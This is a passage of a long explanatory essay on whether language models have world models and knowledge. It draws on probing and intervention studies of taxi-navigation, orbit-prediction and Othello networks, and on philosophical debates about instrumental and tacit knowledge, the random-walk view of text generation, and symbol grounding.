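MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* quotes Keyon Vafa describing the 1% test as closing 1% of the streets, but the experiment gave each turn a 1% chance of a detour and closed no streets. The shortest-route sequences averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of the journeys would include a detour, and roughly a third failed. A single unexpected turn therefore seems usually to have been enough to ruin a route, much as the closed street defeats the shortcut in the six-junction town.

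In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network's internal activity and came to a different conclusion about its map. They could read the taxi's current position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A probe trained on some intersections also predicted where legal moves from others would lead, with 89% accuracy. To test whether the network used this map, they changed its internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without an edit, and chose it in 8% of trials when they inserted a random intersection instead.

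The same network also has a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal but reduced the share of long journeys that reached their destination from 94% to 23%. The network therefore has separate mechanisms for following the streets and for finding the way to a destination.

The impossible streets appeared because the network, despite having a good internal map, sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. The internal directions that represent the 4,516 intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the network can confuse it with another intersection. This happened mostly when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of comparable journeys from the training distribution and 5.4% of those in the map test, but produced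 57% of the illegal outcomes. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The map implied by the network's routes was therefore a poor guide to its internal map.

In the two networks that failed at the first detour, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of the intersections by the same measure. An earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues had placed the taxi correctly in over 90% of cases, but that was an average over journeys, in which busy intersections count for more. Both networks did have a working compass, and they seem to have learned to head for the destination along familiar routes with only a patchy representation of the streets.

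The main reason is probably the training data. A shortest route never shows what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random walks include every kind of turn. The 2024 study found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on computer-generated games coped with forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size trained on random walks, adding this objective raised the accuracy of the street probe from 82% to 95%.

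### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which also applies beyond planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same advance. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers.

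The search returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The task was feasible, because a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. So whatever the network used to make accurate predictions did not make the force easy to learn.

Liu and colleagues traced part of this failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated to the network as distant ones. Its internal map of space was still blurred at the end, so it could hardly represent a force that depends on distance. In a simplified version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training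 inputs to make the network more robust.

The result depended on how much of the orbit the network could see. With 100 past positions, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. With two, the opposite was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because for short time steps

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which gravity determines from the current position alone. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the short-sighted network had to rely on the force. The network that could see more predicted better over long periods, although it had the less general theory. These results come from probes, which show that a network contains a quantity but not that it uses it. The researchers also had to know about forces before they could look for them.

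A "world model" is thus always a model of some particular structure. The Keplerian network has a good model of the shape of orbits, so it has more than a list of positions, but it has not discovered gravity.

These networks were trained only on coordinates, while a language model's training text includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models the positions of planets in five solar systems and the force at ten moments in each, with no hint that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. Models of that generation could easily state Newton's law when asked, so the difficulty was in recognizing that it applied. This was a small test of models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger ones now in use.

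### Rules and shortcuts in the same model

Beckmann and Queloz sort such findings into three tiers of understanding, based on the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does for names and pictures of the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as Michael Jordan's link to basketball, and can track changing facts, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them, as in modular addition.

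A model that reaches a higher tier still has the simpler mechanisms below it. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 using one mechanism that estimates the total at roughly 92, another that computes its last two digits, 95, and a third that computes its last digit, 5. These mechanisms support each other. In Othello-GPT, the internal board operates alongside narrow rules about particular squares and a rough estimate of how far the game has progressed. In the last few moves, the network seems to rely less on the board.

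In research on syllogisms, a model contained a circuit that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of its content could outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit. People make this mistake too, but they can notice and override their shortcuts and tend to look for a few principles that explain many things, according to Beckmann and Queloz, who see little sign of such central control in language models. Their evidence comes mostly from small networks and from models without long intermediate reasoning, so it may understate how well current systems can check a first answer.

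### Knowing facts and knowing a domain

A person who has driven one route to work for years knows that route but may not know the city well enough to find another when the road is closed. The shortest-route network, by contrast, could give directions between thousands of pairs of places that had never appeared together in its training data, but it still failed after one forced turn. Whether its directions came from a reliable process depends, as in Goldman's problem, on how broadly one describes the process, because they were nearly perfect on ordinary journeys but useless on journeys with frequent detours.

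The model's answers on ordinary journeys could still count as thin knowledge, because they were true and it could use them to guide a route. Knowing the domain also requires being able to derive facts that one has not stored, and to change many answers together when one thing in the world changes. The modular-addition network meets the first requirement for its tiny domain, and Othello-GPT comes close to meeting the second when someone edits its internal representation of the board. Neither result supports a general claim about large language models, because a model may apply a rule to one question and use a shortcut for the next.

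The random-walk network is the hardest case to judge. It has an accurate map and uses it, but it loses track of its position on long, unusual journeys. People who get lost this way may still know their city well. If the network does not know Manhattan, the lack of a map can hardly be the reason.

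## Does encoded information count as knowledge?

People who agree about everything inside the taxi network can still disagree about whether it knows Manhattan. Some think having an accurate map and using it to navigate is enough, while others think a network can't know a city any more than a street atlas can. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses "inflationism" for views that attribute mental states to language models and "deflationism" for views that deny them. Some positions on knowledge fall in between, holding that a model has one kind of knowledge but not another.

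### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), a psychologist and a philosopher at Yale, credit language models with instrumental knowledge in *From task structures to world models*. A system has this knowledge if it gives mostly true and relevant answers to a wide enough range of prompts. In the 2024 journal version, they describe it as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument. The model can have it without a picture of the things it writes about, but it must work out what task a prompt sets. For example, a model predicting the words after "TL;DR" will do better if it treats them as a summary of the text above.

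Worldly knowledge, the ordinary human kind, also requires a world model. A person has worldly knowledge that a ball balances on a box more easily than a box balances on a ball only if they use their model of how objects move to grasp this. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times which arrangement is easier to balance, and it gave the right answer every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, GPT-4 wrongly answered in eight of ten attempts that the cube would balance more easily on the sphere.

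They suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the two phrases were as pieces of text. This method works for common phrases but less well for rare ones, whereas someone who pictures the objects should not be misled by a change of words. The test put only two questions to a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about current models, which very likely answer both correctly. But two correct answers would not establish worldly knowledge, since a better shortcut could also produce them.

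Yildirim and Paul speculate that a language model could get a world model from text alone, through compression. A model's weights are too few to hold all its training text, so it has to find a shorter way to reproduce what matters, and one way is to recover the process that produced the text. In the six-junction town, for example, six positions and seven streets can replace 30 routes. But the driver's rule of going east and then north is shorter still, and it fails when a street closes. Compression therefore favours a world model only if such shortcuts predict the training text badly.

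Yildirim and Paul called this step from predicting words to modelling the world "a leap of faith". They took Othello-GPT as evidence that it could happen, but pointed out that the network had seen over a million examples from a very small domain, in which every square had its own token. The evidence from ordinary language was weaker. In one study they cite, the similarities between colour words inside language models correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive between the colours. Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better, but also expected most instrumental knowledge to include only limited worldly knowledge, because a detailed world model takes a lot of resources and most tasks do not need one. People also skip unneeded detail, as when someone sees that spilled water will run to the left without working out its exact path.

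Yildirim and Paul's definition of worldly knowledge requires a world model that matches the world, but it sets no condition on how the match came about, so it doesn't rule out lucky matches. If a novelist invents a city and its street plan happens to fit a real one, the novelist doesn't know the real city. A natural fix would be to require that the world model come from causal contact with the thing it represents. The taxi network would then be a harder case. Its map matches Manhattan because the training sequences came from Manhattan's street plan, but the network has never been in a street. Whether this indirect link is enough contact depends on what perception adds.

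Another problem with the definition of instrumental knowledge is that it seems to exclude thermostats for the wrong reason. A thermostat reliably turns on the heating when a room is cold, but few people would say it knows the temperature. The definition excludes it because it responds to only one kind of input. But a person who knew nothing except the temperature of one room would still know that temperature, and a model that answered questions only about Berlin could know as much about Berlin as one that also wrote poems. A better reason may be that the thermostat can use its information only to control a switch, and cannot combine it with other information to answer a new question. If so, knowledge depends on how flexibly a system can use a piece of information, and a wide range of successful answers is evidence of that flexibility.

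Instrumental knowledge also depends on what a model can produce. By this standard, GPT-5 would not know the 12% of Wikipedia facts that it had encoded but failed to recall even with thinking, though it might recall some of them with a different prompt. It would know an answer that it had never stored but could reliably work out.

### Tacit knowledge

Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge by a model's success and leave open what produces that success. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, instead asks what kind of internal structure would justify attributing knowledge to a model. Her answer is tacit knowledge, a notion the philosopher Martin Davies developed in 1990. Tacit knowledge of a rule lies between knowing it explicitly and merely conforming to it.

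A program has explicit knowledge if it contains a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up to answer a question. At the other extreme, a system conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produces them. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat, and it may be impossible to tell from its answers which rule it uses, if either. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written down anywhere inside it but describes an internal structure that causes its outputs.

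Davies set three conditions. Semantic description means that one can say what the system's internal states stand for. Syntactic structure means that those states have formal properties through which they produce their effects. Causal systematicity means that when a rule covers many cases, the same internal cause operates in all of them.

Suppose a model correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "To see the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" and "The river beside the Eiffel Tower is the". It could do this with three unrelated associations, or a single link between the tower and Paris could contribute to all three answers. The model is causally systematic only in the second case. Researchers can test for this by changing a single link, which should change every answer that depends on it.

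Davies thought that neural networks would not meet his conditions. Budding argues that transformers can, and that some probably do. Her evidence includes the fact-editing experiments of Meng and colleagues. In her account, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin also generated text in which a person walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

A single cause would be expected to produce that result, but the example is a favourable one. Editing a fact often fails to change what the model says about its consequences, and an edit can succeed by masking the old fact. The modular-addition network is a better example. While it relied on memorised sums, its answers to those sums followed the rule for addition, but it had no tacit knowledge of the rule. Once it had switched to rotations, it produced all its answers by a single method, so by Davies's conditions it seems to have acquired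 tacit knowledge of a rule during training. Claude 3.5 used several mechanisms at once to add 36 and 59, so whether a large model has tacit knowledge has to be judged separately for each rule and each fact.

Tacit knowledge also differs from knowledge in the usual sense because it need not be true. After the edit, the model could meet all three conditions for tacitly knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. Budding likewise warns that a network may learn from stereotypes that doctors are typically male. Philosophers who think that only truths can be known would have to add truth as a condition, and most would add justification too. Good evidence for tacit knowledge therefore establishes that the model's answers come from an organised internal representation rather than a collection of separate responses. That would count against the view that models lack such representations, but someone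 could accept it and still think that knowledge requires more.

### Starting from what people observe

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and knowledge. They start from ordinary observations of what it does, such as understanding a question about the capital of France. They then add assumptions about how mental states depend on one another. For example, something that understands a question and answers it presumably believes its answer, and something that has beliefs and aims presumably knows some things. Critics often object that models can't know anything because they lack justification. Cappelen and Dever reply that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs.

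Much of their book is about bad reasons for denying all this. One is the "just an X" fallacy, in which a critic points out that a language model predicts text and concludes that it *merely* predicts text. By the same reasoning, a hundred-dollar bill would be merely dyed linen and cotton, yet it is also worth a hundred dollars. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call such reasoning "Justaism" and object that critics who use it dismiss models without specifying which critical capacities the models lack.

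A more careful critic might say that text prediction fully explains everything a model does, so there is no need to mention beliefs. Cappelen and Dever reply that the critic must either count understanding questions as something a model does, which grants that models understand, or leave it out, which simply assumes that they don't. But the critic can avoid this dilemma, because both sides can describe the facts neutrally, as the strings of text that a model produces in response to other strings. They can then argue about whether the best explanation of those strings includes beliefs. The critic might be right that it doesn't, but would have to produce an explanation that works without them. No one has yet explained a large model's answers in full without referring to what its internal states represent.

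Cappelen and Dever also describe the performance–existence fallacy, which is to infer from a model's errors that it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. This is a fair point, and it applies to the ball and the cube, but errors can still be evidence about a particular piece of knowledge. If GPT-4 gave the wrong answer whenever the words changed, it did not know much about balancing.

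The argument is weakest at its beginning, because a critic who doubts that ChatGPT understands anything will not accept "ChatGPT understood the question" as an observation. In the 1960s, people also felt that ELIZA, a simple chatbot, understood them. Cappelen and Dever think this impression quickly disappears in longer conversations with ELIZA but survives with language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make two objections in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. The first is that models' accuracy can decline in long conversations, but on its own this seems to be an instance of the performance–existence fallacy. The second, better objection is that the impression may be incorrect even if it lasts, because a more capable system might just produce a more durable illusion.

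Cappelen and Dever hold that mechanistic interpretability can't help us discover the mental states of language models, although evidence about a model's internal workings would be the natural way to decide whether the impression is an illusion. This excludes some of the best evidence for their own view, such as the finding that Claude 3.5 represented Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. It is also hard to see what result would lead them to withdraw an observation.

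### The library and the librarian

People don't usually say that a library knows the facts in its books. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as cultural technologies, which people use to pass on what others have learned. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) defends this as the best way to think about them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether a language model is more like a library or a librarian.

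The comparison with a library fits a model that recites the date of a treaty. People found the date and wrote it down, and the model makes it available to someone else. The comparison fits less well when a model gives a correct answer that nobody had written down. The taxi networks gave valid directions between pairs of places that had never appeared together in their training data. The networks derived these directions themselves, though the directions were arguably already implicit in the training routes. A library can't do the same with a geometry book. The book implicitly contains every theorem that follows from its axioms, but someone has to derive them.

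A language model also does some of what a librarian does. It works out what a badly phrased question is about, selects from a large store of material and puts the answer in terms the reader can follow. Yildirim and Paul's "task structure" largely describes this work. However, a librarian can usually say which book an answer came from, and is accountable for sending a reader to the wrong one. If both are part of knowing, a system could do much of a librarian's work without having the librarian's knowledge.

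### A tool with no destination of its own

*LLMs don't know anything* (Goddu, Noë and Thompson, 2024), a direct reply to Yildirim and Paul, compares language models to maps and abacuses. People need knowledge to make and use a map, but the map itself has none, because it is a tool with no destination of its own to reach. On this view, language models also do not carry out tasks of their own, and their answers are true and relevant only by the standards of the people who use them.

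According to Goddu and colleagues, anyone who credits a language model with knowledge has to take three things on faith: that a model of something can become the thing it models, that finding statistical patterns can lead to causal knowledge, and that a language model is an agent. The claim about causal knowledge depends on what people learn by acting on the world. The other two are about what kind of thing a language model is.

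Modelling some things accurately enough means doing them. A program that simulates a calculator, for example, gives correct sums that are as good as the calculator's. A model of a hurricane, however, does not blow anything down. The premise that models are not what they model therefore holds for hurricanes but fails for calculators, so we can't use it to decide whether knowing is more like blowing or more like calculating.

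Part of the disagreement is about terms. Goddu and colleagues object that psychologists already use "instrumental knowledge" for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, such as pressing a lever to get food. Yildirim and Paul's definition requires only that a system succeed at tasks, whoever set them. Language models could therefore have instrumental knowledge in this sense and still be tools.

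The comparison with a map also fit better in 2024, when most people typed a question to a model and read the answer. Current systems can also work as agents for hours at a time. Suppose someone asks one to repair a program that keeps crashing. The system reads the code, runs tests, and finds that two parts of the program write dates in different formats. It corrects the fault, then searches the other files and fixes two more instances. A map does nothing until somebody reads it and works out a route. Here, no person knew about the date formats during the work, and the system's discovery guided everything it did next. The claim that only the user knows is therefore false in this case, because either the system knew what was wrong with the program or nobody did while it was being repaired.

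Goddu and colleagues could accept the second description. An autopilot also corrects an aircraft's course while nobody is paying attention, and few people think it knows where it is going. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue a specified goal with some independence, although people set its objectives and operating conditions. The term fits the repair well because a system can act for hours without having aims of its own. Calling a system an agentic tool does not imply that it knows nothing.

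The argument then depends on whether a system must have purposes of its own in order to know something. Serving other people's purposes does not rule out knowledge, since a taxi driver goes where the passengers want to go and still knows the way. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the driver also has purposes, such as earning a living and getting home safely, and that a language model has none. They may well be right about language models, but they would still have to show that the driver's knowledge of the streets depends on those purposes. The map example does not show this, because a map also lacks everything else that the driver has.

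### Seven stages of judgment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, base their denial on a comparison of human and machine judgment. They divide human judgment into seven stages, match each with something in a language model, and find a break at every one:

| Stage in a person | Counterpart in a language model | Where they differ |
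| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory and social information | Textual prompts | Grounding |
| Perceptual and situational parsing | Tokenisation and preprocessing | Parsing |
| Memory, intuitions and learned concepts | Pattern recognition in embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) | Experience |
| Emotion, motivation and goals | Statistical inference in the network's layers | Motivation |
| Reasoning and integration of information | Integration of the text in the context | Causal reasoning |
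| Monitoring of confidence and errors | Forced confidence and hallucination | Metacognition |
| Judgment that is sensitive to values | Probabilistic prediction | Value |

The left-hand column is a useful list of what goes into human judgment, but the comparisons with language models are less convincing. In the second row, Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who recognises objects, people and intentions in a scene with a program that cuts text into tokens, which they note may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". But tokenisation happens before the network processes anything. A fairer counterpart would be the early layers, which combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation of one particular athlete.

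The first row has a similar problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues observe that a model given only a conversation's transcript may miss sarcasm or a threat that a listener would hear in the speaker's voice. A person with only the transcript might miss it too. They acknowledge that recent models accept sound and images, but regard this access as derivative because the models do not explore their surroundings with a body.

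The lower rows of the table present aspects of one process as separate steps. Inference in the layers, integration of the context and probabilistic prediction all happen in a single run of the network. Matching one of them to emotion and another to values implies that a model has neither emotion nor values. That may be right, but the table assumes it. "Forced confidence and hallucination" describes a failure, and it would take evidence about how models handle uncertainty to show that they have no better way of handling it.

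### Is generating text a random walk?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also offer a more general argument that would make comparing the stages almost unnecessary. At each step, the program picks the next token w at random, with the probability P(w | c) that the model assigns to it given the text so far, c. They describe this as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry transition probabilities. The walk may stay for a long time in regions of common phrases, but these are only places where probability is concentrated. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They conclude that language models do not form beliefs or models of the world, and that an apparent conclusion is only the end of a path through the graph.

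The description of sampling is correct but leaves out how the model computes P(w | c), which is where any belief or world model would have to be. The simplest statistical models of language, called Markov models, predict the next word from only the last word or two, so their probabilities can come from a table of counts. A large language model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, texts of 1,000 tokens. No table could have a row for each, and almost none of them has ever been written. For nearly every text, the network has to compute the probabilities from something more general that it has learned.

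Two systems can also take the same walk through different mechanisms. The modular-addition network had almost the same transition probabilities on its training sums before and after it learned to add. A description of the walk on those sums would miss this change, even though the change determined how the network would answer every sum outside the training set.

The argument also does not depend on anything specific to machines. When a person writes a letter, each possible next word has some probability given the words already on the page, so one could describe the letter as a random walk through English. That would not mean the writer had no beliefs, because the writer's beliefs are part of why some words are more probable than others.

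Describing text generation as a random walk does not settle what happens inside the model at each step, and experiments have found more there than the random-walk argument allows. When researchers replaced Claude 3.5's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Its text generation was a random walk before and after the change, but only a description of its internal states could have predicted the new answer. Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi network had internal models of a board and a city, and used them. These networks are small, but they sample their outputs in the same way as large ones, so sampling cannot rule out a world model.

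Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You can't fight in here! This is BBS!*, use the term "String Statistics Strawman" for a closely related mistake, the idea that language models cannot be linguistically competent because they are statistical models like the earlier Markov models. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, similarly conclude that "LLMs can only predict next-tokens" does not imply any fundamental limit on cognition. This conclusion leaves open whether a system that predicts tokens knows anything.

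Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger point about what models are trained to do. Predicting text rewards common falsehoods as well as truths, and changing how randomly the program samples does not make it favour truths. But they go too far in saying that text generation optimises for fit to the distribution of text and not for correctness, because training with automatic checks rewards correct answers in subjects where such checks are possible. The random-walk argument also relies on the assumption that a model's internal states do not differ between true and false outputs, which is a separate factual question.

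### Disagreements about facts and about the word "know"

Murray Shanahan once wrote that a bare-bones language model "does not really know anything", because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects many readers' interpretation that such models are therefore nothing more than predictors. His project, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, concerns the use and misuse of words, not metaphysics.

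The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute may be only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing what disagreement remains. Without the word "know", Davies and Budding still disagree about whether a neural network can have a single internal cause behind many related answers. This is a factual question that researchers can investigate by changing the network's internal states. Yildirim and Paul's question about the ball and the box also remains, because GPT-4 either used a model of how objects move or did not. The claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models form no models of the world doesn't depend on the word either. It is false of some networks and partly unresolved for large ones.

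Other disagreements are partly about wording. Goddu and colleagues agree with Yildirim and Paul that language models produce many true and useful answers, and that this differs from what people ordinarily do. If one side calls it "instrumental knowledge" and the other calls it the successful use of a tool, they may still expect a model to give the same answers. They still disagree about whether prediction could ever lead to an understanding of causes.

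Cappelen and Dever's dispute with their critics is harder to classify. Banning the word "know" would not end it, because Cappelen and Dever also say that ChatGPT understands, believes and wants things, and the critics deny each of these claims. Yet the two sides could agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree, because they differ on what counts as evidence of a mind.

The choice of words can matter in practice even when the difference is purely verbal. A doctor who hears that a system knows which drugs are dangerous together may take its answer as settled. If she hears instead that the system contains that information and usually retrieves it, she has a reason to ask how often it fails and whether this patient's drugs are among the rare ones. The same internal state could fit both descriptions. Thin knowledge is enough to say that the system contains the information and usually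 retrieves it, but whether it justifies saying that the system knows depends on what a doctor needs to assume about someone who knows.

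## Perception, bodies and action

A doctor who diagnoses measles has usually seen the rash before, while a language model trained only on text has learned about measles entirely from what people wrote. Doctors also learned most of what they know about measles this way, so the difference may matter less than it first seems. But it matters a great deal if words can have no meaning for a system that has never perceived anything.

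### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, not just a meaning for the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more words to look up. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, since codebreakers have done similar things by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

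Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing it is about. Harnad proposed that the senses provide it. A person who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina. These copies help to tell one horse from another, but they vary too much to show what all horses have in common. So the person also learns which features separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else they might confuse with a horse, and the word "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. Once some words are grounded this way, sentences can ground the rest. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, may then recognise the first zebra they see.

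On Harnad's account, most words can get their meaning from other words, as long as some get it from the senses. He was criticizing older AI programs, which followed explicit rules for handling symbols, and he thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the sensory features. A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text receives the word "horse" without any images, sounds or other sensory data from horses.

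### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used a story to apply this worry to language models. Two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

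Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the expressions. They make the same point about a model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do. A program's meaning here is the function that maps its inputs to its outputs, and the training data include neither.

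The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction was that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When Bender and Koller described the bear attack to GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models by then often gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. Unlike the octopus, which had only two people's conversations to learn from, these models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks and instructions for building catapults.

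The claim about meaning still stands after this change. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus whose replies are so good that A never notices the switch, and many readers will still feel that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is. No test of its replies could settle whether those readers are right, so the argument has to depend on what connects a word to a thing.

### What connects a word to a thing

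Researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections, which Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate with the word "dog":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations, such as a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The shared understanding that two speakers reach about what they are discussing |
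| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, as in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to actual dogs. The other kinds connect representations to each other and don't explain how any of them comes to be about dogs. This is also true of sensorimotor grounding, the core of Harnad's solution, because something must still make a mental image an image of a dog.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. Millions of people have one from birth. A network trains on the recordings, learning to predict the next few seconds from what came before, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its word for "coconut" would be linked to the look, weight and taste of coconuts, but the network would have only recordings of other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière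 regard the difference from text as one of degree, even though the recordings would carry far more information about coconuts.

They take their account of reference from mainstream theories of how brain states represent things. The internal state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. But a representation can be mistaken, which smoke cannot, so the state must also have a history that gave it the job of carrying that information. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured animals with these neurons because of that response. If one of these neurons fires when no edge is present, that firing is an error.

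A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, since dogs affect what people write about them, and this writing affects the model's weights. Later training can help it meet the second. If developers reward true answers, training will tend to preserve an internal state that helps the model answer questions about Berlin correctly, and the state helps because it matches the facts about Berlin. In a 2026 post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this their most straightforward argument. They suggest more tentatively that training on prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a network like Othello-GPT predicts moves better if it tracks the board.

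The argument works better when a program checks the answers than when people rate them. Raters reward what seems true to them, so training may preserve a state because it matches what people believe about Berlin, even if they are wrong. In a comment under the post, a reader raises the broader worry that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide them to success. If that gives a controller's states meaning, then meaning of this kind is very common. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they do not think that a system with meaningful internal states must have a mind or understand language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that only referential grounding matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

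Reference can also be explained more directly, through the history of the words themselves. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic accidentally tracing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a friend taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. He has read one short article about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though Luke has never met him and has only one substantial belief about him, which is false.

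Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can tell. A model trained on the article Luke read would have received the same word with the same history, even if it had no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the question is whether models belong to the community, and that a lack of sensory experience does not answer it. They do not claim to prove that models do belong.

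If they are right, referring to something requires very little. That helps to answer the octopus argument but does little to show that a model has knowledge, since Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

### A thinker with no senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that a system without senses could in principle think, not just produce words that refer. He rejects the thesis that it is impossible to think without having, or having once had, the ability to sense. A counterexample would be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental imagery. One can imagine such a being that thinks only about arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that we should accept such a system as possible unless someone finds a reason why it isn't.

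Chalmers knows of no human being who has been a pure thinker, and a person born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. But the thesis that thinking requires senses is about all possible thinkers, so facts about human development do not establish it. Theories on which human concepts are partly sensory do not establish it either, and they are much less plausible for "two" than for "red". The riskier step in his argument is inferring that pure thinkers are possible because we can imagine them. Before chemistry, people could presumably imagine water that contained no hydrogen, even though such water is impossible. Thinking might likewise turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses. Chalmers allows for such a discovery but sees no good candidate.

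A pure thinker would have a narrow mental life. It could use the concepts of logic, mathematics, existence and cause, and could wonder whether something outside it was causing its thoughts. It would not fully have the concepts "red", "loud" or "painful", and perhaps not the ordinary concept of space. It also could not think of a perceived object as "this" or "that". Text would greatly expand what it could think about. After reading about Obama or water, it could think about them through the history of those words, but its grasp of red would still be incomplete.

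Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses would not stop language models from thinking, but not that they do think, since there are other arguments against that.

### Relying on other people's experience

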